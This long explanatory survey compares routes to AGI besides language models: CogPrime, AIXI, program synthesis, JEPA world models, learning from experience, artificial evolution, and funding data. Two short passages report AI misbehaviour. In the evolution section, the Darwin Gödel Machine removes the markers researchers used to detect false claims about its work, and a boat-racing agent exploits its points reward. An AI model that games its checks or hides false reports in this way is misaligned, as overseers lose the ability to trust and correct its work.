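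Goertzel and colleagues think human-level AGI has too many interdependent parts for a simple architecture, and they count language models and anything centred on them as simple. If they are right, most of the field is working on the wrong kind of system. The main reply is that simple architectures have learned many of the abilities human-level AGI needs from data, while more complicated designs have not yet shown them. Goertzel found the idea of writing down all of a human's knowledge by hand absurd, but when he tried self-organising programs instead, he found it very hard to get them to do anything.

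### The 2022 verdict for CogPrime

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) compares brain emulation, AIXI and CogPrime, a detailed AGI design for the original OpenCog, and concludes that CogPrime would produce the quickest results.

CogPrime chooses actions using statements of the form

Context + Procedure → Goal, with probability p

For example, if the context is a closed door and the goal is to get into the next room, turning the handle succeeds with a probability of 0.9. One module uses probabilistic logic to work out the context, and another searches for procedures likely to achieve the goal. If one module can't make progress, it can call on another. Goertzel calls this cognitive synergy, and CogPrime depends on it because each module would take far too long by itself.

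Rathi argued mainly that CogPrime was more feasible than brain emulation or AIXI. Brain emulation needed scanners that would not exist until the 2030s or later, and AIXI cannot run on any computer, whereas the technology for CogPrime was "mostly available". But both alternatives are very difficult, so being more feasible than them does not make CogPrime likely to work. Rathi took his account of CogPrime largely from books that Goertzel co-wrote, and he reported no test in which its modules had improved each other's performance.

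Later developments have weakened Rathi's verdict. He thought that networks of simple units had so far failed at abstract reasoning and complex language, and that nobody could build AGI from them alone without first understanding how such abilities arise. ChatGPT, which is built on such a network, appeared before the end of 2022. OpenCog's developers were also replacing the software that CogPrime was meant to run on, partly so that it could handle larger problems, which suggests that the technology was less available than he thought. By 2023 they were describing CogPrime as the "historical default" model of the mind for Hyperon, the replacement software. Nobody has completed a version of CogPrime that shows general intelligence.

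### AIXI

Marcus Hutter took a very different approach in 2000. Instead of designing a mind, he wrote down what the best possible agent would do if it had unlimited computing power. At step k, the agent, called AIXI, takes the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a, o, r | The agent's action, what it observes next and the reward it receives, at each step |
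| U | A universal computer, which can run any program |
| q | A program that might describe the world: given the actions, it outputs the observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of that program in bits |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The program's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| The last Σ | Add up the weights of all the programs that fit this history |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the final step, m |
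| The other Σ's and max's | Average over what might happen after each action, and assume that the agent also chooses its later actions as well as possible |
| arg max | Take the action with the highest result |

The weights are a form of Occam's razor. Suppose AIXI has observed 0, 1, 0, 1, and only two programs fit. One is 3 bits long and continues to alternate. The other is 5 bits long and outputs only 1s after the fourth number. (Real programs would be longer.) Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32, which add up to 5/32. Dividing each weight by this total gives the first program 80% and the second 20%, so AIXI assigns an 80% probability to the next number being 0.

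It may still bet on 1. If a correct bet on 0 earns 1 point and a correct bet on 1 earns 5, the expected rewards are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 5 = 1, so betting on 1 is better. If the next number is 1, the first program no longer fits the history, and the second gets all the weight.

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check and some of them never finish. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will eventually stop, so a computer cannot reliably identify the programs that never finish and skip them.

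Hutter's own solution, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l and stops each one after time t. This makes the calculation finite, but the time needed for each decision grows as t × 2^l. With l = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, and a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take 40,000 years even if each program needed only one operation. A hundred bits can store only about 12 typed characters, so programs of that length can describe very little of the world. Rathi also discusses a version by Susumu Katayama, who avoided the stopping problem by using a programming language in which every program is certain to finish, but this version still takes exponentially long.

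Researchers have made more progress by leaving out most of the programs that AIXI considers. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an agent that considered only a family of simple predictors based on recent events, and sampled possible futures instead of working through them all. Without being given the rules, it learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man with a limited view of the maze, though it did much better at the two smaller games than at Pac-Man. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the output of randomly generated programs to train neural networks to predict roughly as AIXI would. Larger networks generally came closer to this goal.

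Supporters of AIXI value it because it gives AGI research an exact target. Rathi proposed using it as a benchmark even though he doubted that anyone could build a useful approximation. Hutter's formula also settles questions that most definitions of intelligence leave vague, such as how an agent should weigh a simple explanation against a complicated one.

The target is not fully exact, however, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language alters the weights only by a limited factor, which usually stops mattering once a predictor has seen enough data. But an agent also chooses which data to collect. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can give a lot of weight to a world in which the agent loses all future reward if it ever tries anything new. AIXI would then never try anything new and so never discover its mistake.

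Wang's more basic objection is that intelligence consists of coping with limited knowledge and resources, so a theory that assumes unlimited computing power leaves out the main problem. The history of the approximations supports this view, since most of the work of making them usable has gone into deciding what to ignore.

### Searching for a short program

Program synthesis applies AIXI's bias toward short programs on a much smaller scale. The computer gets a few examples of inputs and outputs and searches for a program that turns each input into its output.

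Suppose the first example turns the list [1, 2, 3] into [6, 4, 2], and the available operations are to reverse the list, sort it into ascending order, double every number or drop the first number. The computer tries the four one-step programs, then the 16 two-step programs, and so on. The table shows some of its attempts and their results on a second example, which turns [1, 3, 2] into [4, 6, 2].

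| Program | Result on [1, 2, 3] | Result on [1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Double | [2, 4, 6], wrong | |
| Reverse | [3, 2, 1], wrong | |
| Reverse, then double | [6, 4, 2], right | [4, 6, 2], right |
| Sort, reverse, then double | [6, 4, 2], right | [6, 4, 2], wrong |

The last two programs both fit the first example. Preferring short programs leads to the correct one, and the second example confirms it. This program works on lists of any length. For example, given [4, 1, 5], it returns [10, 2, 8].

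François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, has made the best-known case for this route. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. He created the first ARC-AGI benchmark to test this. In each task, the solver sees a few examples of a transformation of coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid. People often work out the rule from two or three examples, and program synthesis can do the same.

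Its main problem is the number of possible programs. With four operations there are 64 three-step programs, but with 100 operations there are a trillion six-step programs, and the puzzles can require even longer ones. Chollet wants to use neural networks to guess which programs are worth trying. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced a laboratory, Ndea, to work on this combination.

Without a learned guide, the search solves only a small share of the puzzles. In 2020 an entrant known as icecuber won a competition on the first ARC-AGI by searching through combinations of handwritten grid operations, solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2025 Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer reported solving 52% of the benchmark's public test puzzles, using openly available language models to write the programs. Their system, SOAR, is unrelated to Laird's architecture. The two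 results come from different puzzles, so the comparison is only approximate.

In this system, the language model wrote every candidate program and revised the ones that failed. Ordinary code ran each program on the examples and kept the most successful. The team also trained the model on its failed programs, since a program that fails on one puzzle is a correct solution to a different one. In the list example, "reverse" fails, but it solves a puzzle that turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. This gave the model new practice material without human solutions. The system still depended heavily on what the model had learned about programming from human code, and the model may have seen some of the public puzzles before, because they had been online for years.

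In 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu applied the preference for short descriptions without using a language model. Their system, CompressARC, trained a tiny neural network from scratch on each puzzle to search for the most compact description of that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmark. That is impressive for a system with no earlier training, but only about what icecuber had achieved with handwritten operations five years before.

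The strongest objection to Chollet is that large language models now do well on his own benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3. A possible answer is the suggestion he made in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first ARC-AGI, that it was searching for programs written in ordinary language as it reasoned. OpenAI had not published enough detail for anyone to check this, but the idea is plausible. In September 2025 Jeremy Berman got the highest score at the time on ARC-AGI-2, 29.4%, after replacing the Python programs in his earlier system with English instructions, which a language model both wrote and followed.

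If instructions in English count as programs, the leading AI companies are already pursuing a version of program synthesis, so the route is hard to call undervalued. If only programs in a formal language count, Chollet can still argue that they are more reliable, because a computer executes them exactly, while a language model can make mistakes when following its own instructions. Berman switched to English because many of the rules were easy to describe in a sentence but awkward to write in Python.

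## World models, learning from experience and evolution

A language model gets most of its knowledge from what people have written. Some researchers would rather have a system learn by watching a real or simulated world, acting in it, or evolving in it over many generations, none of which involves copying a brain's wiring.

### Joint-embedding prediction

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A robot could use one to test a movement before making it. Early world models predicted the pixels of the next image, or learned a compressed description from which they had to redraw the image, according to *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026). In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the model predicts the compressed description, called an embedding, without redrawing the image.

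LeCun and others at Meta trained a version on over a million hours of internet video, as Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*. Each training step has three stages:

1. The program hides parts of a video clip, and a network called the encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers, its embedding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes these embeddings and the positions of the hidden patches, and estimates the embeddings of the missing parts.
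3. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. The program compares its embeddings of the hidden patches with the predicted ones, and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The difference is the sum of the absolute errors. If the predictor outputs (0.6, 0.2) for a patch whose embedding is (0.5, 0.4), the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

The encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every patch the same embedding, but the predictions would then be useless. To prevent this "collapse", Assran and colleagues never train the copy directly and instead set its weights to a slow moving average of the encoder's weights. Other versions of JEPA penalize embeddings that bunch together.

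JEPA models avoid predicting pixels because many pixels are unpredictable. Nobody can tell where each leaf on a tree will be a second from now. If a leaf is equally likely to be in either of two places, a model scored on its pixel predictions may do best by predicting a blur across both. A JEPA encoder can leave the leaf's exact position out of the embedding, because including a detail that the predictor cannot predict only adds to the loss. But the encoder may also discard something a robot needs, such as the position of a small screw. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that their world model is limited by the information its embeddings contain.

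### Planning with a world model

Watching videos does not show a robot what its own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. To give the robot a task, they show it a picture of the result they want. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

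distance = |P(current state, actions) − E(goal picture)|

where E is the encoder and P the predictor. The planner samples 800 possible actions at random, predicts the result of each, and samples the next 800 near the best of them. After ten rounds the robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and starts again.

This took 16 seconds per action. The same planner needed four minutes with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, while trying only a tenth as many candidates. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) calls this a 15-fold advantage, but per candidate it is 150-fold. The JEPA predictor is faster partly because it doesn't generate pixels and partly because it is smaller, with 300 million parameters to Cosmos's 7 billion. Sixteen seconds is still slow for a robot, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) counts this repeated search as a drawback of the method.

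The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. The team ran only ten trials per task in each laboratory, and gave the planner two intermediate pictures, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination, as well as the final one.

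A larger Meta experiment dropped the intermediate pictures. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The table compares the largest predictor with π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions.

| Task on a real robot arm | RoboJEPA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% |
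| Lift it | 50% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 27% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against reading this as a contest, because the two models received their goals in different forms and the word "lift" is rare in π0.5's training data. Comparing RoboJEPA's 27% with V-JEPA 2's results on a similar task is more interesting. RoboJEPA did worse without the intermediate pictures that people supplied to V-JEPA 2, even though its predictor is over 25 times larger. The tests differed in other ways too, but the drop suggests that those people had been doing part of the planning.

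RoboJEPA did show that world models can improve predictably with more computing, as language models do. The prediction error followed the formula

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the computing used in training, E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, and A, α and γ are fitted numbers. After fitting the formula to models with up to 2 billion parameters, the team could predict the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models closely. In simulation, models learned to move the arm after about 10²⁰ FLOP of training, to reach around an obstacle after 10²¹, and to push an object towards a target after 10²². But the largest models were already close to E. Further progress will probably require more varied robot data, which is much harder to collect than text.

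Long tasks are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, deals with this by stacking several world models. Each level predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down. This repeats down to the lowest level, which chooses the actual movements.

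In a simulated maze, a three-level stack raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73% while using less computation to plan. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the details of its legs, although nobody had specified which information to keep. When all levels shared the same embeddings, the success rate was only a little over half as high, so planning in longer steps did not alone explain the improvement. Adding a third level worsened performance on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The team tried the method on video of real robots but did not use it to control one.

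These systems borrow only loosely from the brain. Assran and colleagues cite the psychological theory that people carry an internal model of the world, and Zhang and colleagues point out that higher areas of the cortex also work on slower timescales. But the networks are transformers that learn by backpropagation.

### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, and calls language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Paris in September 2026 he repeated that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He thinks learning to predict the next word is a poor way to learn how the physical world behaves.

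One of his arguments is that children take in far more data than language models do. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 20 megabytes a second passing along the optic nerves, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in total. That is about 50 times the text used to train the largest language models. But bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, since most of what the eye sees barely changes from one moment to the next. JEPA itself works by discarding most of this detail, and people who are blind from birth still develop general intelligence.

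He also argues that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has a probability e of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. This argument depends mostly on the errors being irretrievable. Models trained on checkable tasks often find and correct their mistakes, and by 2026 they were completing software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. JEPA planners also feed their predictions back in as inputs, and Assran and colleagues list error accumulation among the limitations of their own system.

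LeCun's argument is stronger for robots. Text contains little about how a cup feels as it starts to slip, and training on text alone has not made a machine good at housework. Whether that blocks AGI depends on the definition, since one that covers only cognitive work may not require physical skill.

World models and language models can also be parts of one system. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos. Meta has continued to work on JEPA without LeCun, and Google DeepMind and Nvidia build world models that generate video. The leading companies are therefore already pursuing world models, but they have not adopted LeCun's view that language should come later and matter less.

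### What AlphaZero learned without human games

David Silver and Richard Sutton object to language models for a different reason. They think a system that learns from people will have trouble going beyond what people know, and that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. Their favourite evidence is AlphaZero, a program that a DeepMind team led by Silver built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

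AlphaZero was given only the rules and began with random play, whereas DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had started by imitating human Go players. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore several hundred continuations, with more of them following moves that turn out well.

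Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search then tries 800 continuations, of which 100 start with A, 600 with B and 100 with C. Training moves the network's probabilities towards 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%, so next time it will suggest B with less searching. Training also moves the network's estimate of who will win towards the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats as the program plays against itself.

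In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It later won 155 games of a 1,000-game match, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is excellent evidence that a machine can gain superhuman skill without human examples. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaZero had several advantages that the world rarely offers:

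- The rules told it exactly what each move would do, so it had a perfect world model.
- Every game ended with a clear result.
- A lost game cost almost nothing, and the program could start another immediately.
- Its opponent was always about as good as it was.

DeepMind's MuZero did without the first advantage in 2019 by learning its own model of the game, which predicted only what mattered for choosing moves. The others are harder to do without. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. At an hour per attempt, the same number of real-world attempts would take about 5,000 years, and a robot would probably break long before then.

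Rewards are also easy to get wrong. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, caught fire repeatedly, and scored more than people who finished the race. For a task like running a school well, nobody could write down a score that would be safe to maximise.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI is ready to apply AlphaZero's lesson more widely. They expect the next agents to become superhuman by learning predominantly from experience. The essay is a chapter of a book on designing intelligence, Crouse (2025) notes in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*

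They want four changes. An agent should learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It should act on the world through computers, instruments and robots as well as words. Its rewards should come from measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of its answer. And it should be free to reason in ways that people do not.

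A person could still choose the goal. In their health example, someone asks to get fitter, and the agent combines measurements of sleep, exercise and heart rate into a reward. If that reward leads to bad advice, the person's feedback can correct it. This is a sensible way to deal with badly chosen rewards, but it brings human judgment back into a system that was supposed to depend on it less. The feedback may also come only after the advice has done harm.

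AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is a recent example of learning from experience. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated some 100 million more, with software checking each step. Its results support this approach, but they also show how useful human data is at the beginning, since a program that typed random symbols would hardly ever earn a reward.

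Sutton would go further than the essay. In his slides, he presents the history of AI as a reluctant movement towards experience, ending with a system whose knowledge consists entirely of predictions about its own experience. He calls his proposed architecture OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop.

Suppose a household robot finds that it often does well when a certain drawer is open. OaK would make opening the drawer a separate task and learn an option for it. The robot would then learn to predict what follows when it uses that option, and could plan with "open the drawer" as a single step. If this succeeded, the robot would have new features to notice and new tasks to set itself, and every part of the system would keep learning.

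Nobody has built a complete version. One obstacle is that ordinary neural networks struggle to keep learning indefinitely. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks and found that they gradually lost the ability to learn anything new. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented this in their tests, but the tests were far simpler than what a robot would encounter in long-term use.

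The leading companies already do some of what Silver and Sutton want, since they use reinforcement learning to train language models. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* makes the same connection. These companies mostly lack an agent that keeps changing its weights as it works. Research on learning from experience draws more on the study of animal learning than on brain anatomy.

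### Evolution and open-ended search

Artificial evolution shares the main attraction of brain emulation, which is that nobody has to understand intelligence first. A program creates a population of candidate systems, tests them, keeps the best, and makes altered copies of those for the next round. This imitates the process that produced the brain, but borrows nothing from the brain unless the candidates are neural networks.

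Selecting for the final goal can fail, because the steps towards it may not look like progress. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved simulated robots to escape from a maze with misleading dead ends. Only 3 of 40 runs succeeded when they selected the robots that finished nearest the exit, but 39 succeeded when they ignored the exit and selected robots that ended up somewhere new. In a much larger space of possibilities, though, most new behaviour would be useless.

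Natural evolution also keeps producing new problems, as when faster prey select for faster predators. In 2019 Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley imitated this with POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the two-legged walkers that cross them. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tries walkers from one course on others. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that the team could not solve by training walkers on them directly.

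The same year, Clune proposed this as a possible route to general AI. Researchers would build an "AI-generating algorithm" to search for the network's layout, learning method and training tasks, instead of designing an intelligent system by hand. He thought this might be faster than finding all the parts of intelligence separately and working out how to combine them. However, it would need an enormous amount of computing.

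### The energy cost of evolving a mind

The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) suspected that the energy cost alone might rule evolution out. In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, he wrote the cost as

E = g × p × e

where g is the number of generations, p the size of the population, and e the energy needed to simulate and test one candidate. Evolving a robot controller of about 100 artificial neurons might take 1,000 generations of 100 candidates and use 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per candidate.

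Winfield's later essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, extends this to human-equivalent AI. He assumes that such an AI would need about as many neurons and synapses as a person, and that more complex candidates would take longer to test. He guesses that each candidate would need 0.1 exajoules (10¹⁷ joules) of energy. He multiplies this by a million to cover the generations, populations, competing species and failed attempts, which gives 100,000 exajoules. People used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so at that rate the project would use all the world's energy for nearly 200 years.

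Both main assumptions are very uncertain. A million candidates is probably too few, since it is only ten times as many as in the small robot experiment, and Winfield himself calls the figure very optimistic. His figure of 0.1 exajoules per candidate looks far too high. The simple estimate for running a human brain was 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule. Twenty years of simulated life would therefore use about 4 × 10¹² joules, some 25,000 times less than he assumes. A more detailed brain model could easily use enough extra energy to cancel that difference.

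Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. His upper limit, 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules, is all the solar energy that living things have ever captured. His lower limit, about 8,000 exajoules, is the food energy used by seven successive populations of human ancestors, but the result in each row of his table is ten times too high, and the correct total is about 800. Neither limit is a good guide to how much energy an engineer would need, since an engineer can start from an existing network and train it by backpropagation. Winfield also points out that complex creatures evolved among other evolving creatures, and that nobody knows how much of that ecosystem a simulation would have to include.

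### Letting a language model propose the changes

Most random changes to a program break it. Recent systems avoid much of this waste by using a language model to suggest the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses Gemini models to suggest improvements to some of them, and scores the results automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. Google also reported that one of its scheduling rules recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

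Clune and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own software. It keeps weaker versions as well as strong ones because later improvements may build on any of them. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside it stayed the same, so the gains came from the better tools and workflows it had evolved. In one test it also cheated by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims about its work.

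These searches need far fewer attempts than blind evolution, but they still need a way to score each attempt automatically. They also depend on human text, because their proposals come from a model trained on human-written code. If language models have some limit that prevents AGI, an evolutionary search that relies on them for ideas might well run into the same limit. Blind search would avoid that limit but use an enormous amount of energy.

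## Whether the other routes are neglected

World models, symbolic systems and artificial evolution receive much less money than large language models, but that alone doesn't make them neglected. A route may get little money because it has little promise, in which case giving it more would be a mistake.

### Little money and too little money

To judge whether a route is neglected, it helps to ask what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose funding has diminishing returns, so that when a route already receives x billion dollars, extra money raises the chance of reaching AGI by some date at a rate of a/x per billion. Here a measures how promising the route is.

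| Route | Promise, a | Funding, x | Gain per extra billion, a/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | 0.8 | $400 billion | 0.002 |
| Small route with some promise | 0.01 | $0.5 billion | 0.02 |
| Small route with little promise | 0.001 | $0.5 billion | 0.002 |

With a = 0.01, the small route is 80 times less promising than the main one, but it is neglected because the next dollar does ten times as much good there. With a = 0.001, the next dollar does equally well on either route, so there is no reason to move money between them, even though the main route gets 800 times as much funding.

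These gains are rates, and they fall as a route's funding grows. An extra $1 billion would triple the small route's budget and add about 0.011 when a is 0.01. The best split in this model funds each route in proportion to its a, so the small route would get 1/81 of the combined $400.5 billion, or about $4.9 billion.

All the values are invented, and the real dispute is over *a*. LeCun thinks *a* is high for world models and low for language models, while the companies that spend the most on language models evidently disagree. The scepticism in the AAAI survey might be a reason to lower *a* for the main route, but it isn't evidence for any other route.

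The formula also overstates how neglected a route with almost no funding is, because a/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. In some projects, a small grant might achieve nothing until total funding passes a threshold. A tenth of the money for a brain scan, for example, does not buy a tenth of a working emulation. A backup that would fail along with the main route should also have a lower a, for the reason given in the calculation of which route finishes first.

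### What researchers have crowded into

Counting papers cannot measure promise, but it can show whether research has become concentrated, and on what. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort AI papers from a large preprint server into 557 topics. One of their measures of diversity was

D = Σ pᵢ·pⱼ·dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. Topics count as distant if they seldom appear in the same paper. If a field divides its work equally between two similar kinds of neural network, with a distance of 0.2, D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An equal division between neural networks and logic, with a distance of 0.8, gives 0.4. If neural networks then take 90% of the work, D falls to 0.144.

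The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, both by this measure and by a simpler one that ignores distance. A third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, showed a smoother and somewhat different pattern. "Stagnation" therefore describes the results better than "narrowing", at least up to August 2020, when the data end. Topics in computer vision and language grew quickly, while those centred on symbolic methods lost share.

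Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a clearer change in a newer study, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, which analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They calculated a Gini coefficient to measure how unequally researchers used the field's main keywords. It is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all use. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017.

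Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who changed fields within computer science. About 54% of the moves were into AI from other fields. At most about 46% could have been out of AI, so AI gained more researchers than it lost. Established, mid-career researchers were the most likely to move, and they left the work they were known for.

They worry that this leaves fewer ideas for the next breakthrough to build on. After each major advance, the number of ideas in active use reached a new high and then fell, and the fall was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. But this analysis counts an "idea" as a noun that appears in at least ten papers a year for two years in a row. Researchers may have stopped using a word without abandoning what it described. The period since ChatGPT is also too short for a firm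 conclusion, as they acknowledge.

Neither study sorts papers by route to AGI. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) comes closer, with a count of 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. It found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, rose from almost none before 2021 to 2,101, or 11%.

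Reinforcement learning grew slightly faster than the conferences as a whole. It went from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, which raised its share from 5.6% to 6.1%. Some of this work now serves language models, and Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that it helped drive the recent growth.

The keyword "world model" appeared on 40 papers in 2025, up from 4 in 2023. The keyword "large language models" appeared on about 1,296, or 32 times as many. This is a fairer comparison than using the 3,720 papers with any keyword containing "language model", because it compares one keyword with another. It probably still exaggerates the difference, since researchers who train a model to predict video may not call it a world model.

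Small topics are hard to track in such data. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), a study of papers on language, vision and machine learning, lists offline reinforcement learning (learning from recorded actions) among the five topics that declined most between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024, but Khanbayov and Kurban found that it was still growing after 2022. Both studies show a large rise in work on language models and diffusion models.

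Brain simulation is not among the leading or fast-growing topics that Khanbayov and Kurban discuss. Its researchers mostly publish in neuroscience journals, so its absence from AI conferences is weak evidence of how much brain simulation research exists, but good evidence that AI researchers have not concentrated on it. They have concentrated on large neural networks, so the complaint that other routes are neglected makes more sense if it blames the focus on those networks.

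### The hardware lottery

A method can lose support because it doesn't suit the available machines. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by 1989, but ordinary processors were then bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Much of the special hardware built for AI in the 1980s favoured logic programs, as did the programming languages that AI students had to learn. Neural networks became practical only after researchers began using graphics processors, which were designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same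 task with two cores and four graphics processors.

The winning methods can then make it harder for others to succeed, because chip designers now optimise for the operations that neural networks use most. Hooker describes how capsule networks, a design meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that had made other networks fast. A researcher with an unusual method can't easily get a chip designed for it, because developing one typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which generates text by denoising and could lose out to transformers because chips suit transformers better.

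The hardware explanation for neglect fits spiking networks and brain emulation best, because graphics processors run both inefficiently. It is much less convincing for world models, since one such design, JEPA, uses transformers and runs on the same chips as a language model.

The decline of symbolic AI is hard to blame on hardware. The approach had suitable machines and languages, and it had its chance when it dominated the field from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, though its supporters can say that it never had today's computing power.

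Hooker admits that nobody can easily test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The history she recounts shows that a good method can lose out for decades, which is a reason to continue some unpopular research, but it doesn't show which research to continue.

### New money for other routes

Investors have recently put large sums into some of the alternatives. LeCun's company AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. It had about a dozen employees, and The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* calls the deal Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major fundraising). World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded to build world models of three-dimensional spaces, had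 also recently raised $1 billion.

In September, a third company working on world models, confusingly named Emulate, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, as Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. Its founders had worked on Genie, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds.

The completed deals total about $2.5 billion, including the $500 million for Flourish, the brain-inspired company. If that money has to last three years, it comes to about $840 million a year. That would be 28% of the main route's budget if the largest technology companies spend $3 billion a year on AGI research, the deliberately low figure used earlier, but less than 3% if they spend $30 billion.

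Not all of this money is for AGI. AMI hopes to sell its models for use in healthcare and industry, though its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has warned investors not to expect a product within months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. If he is right, future funding totals for this route will be even harder to interpret.

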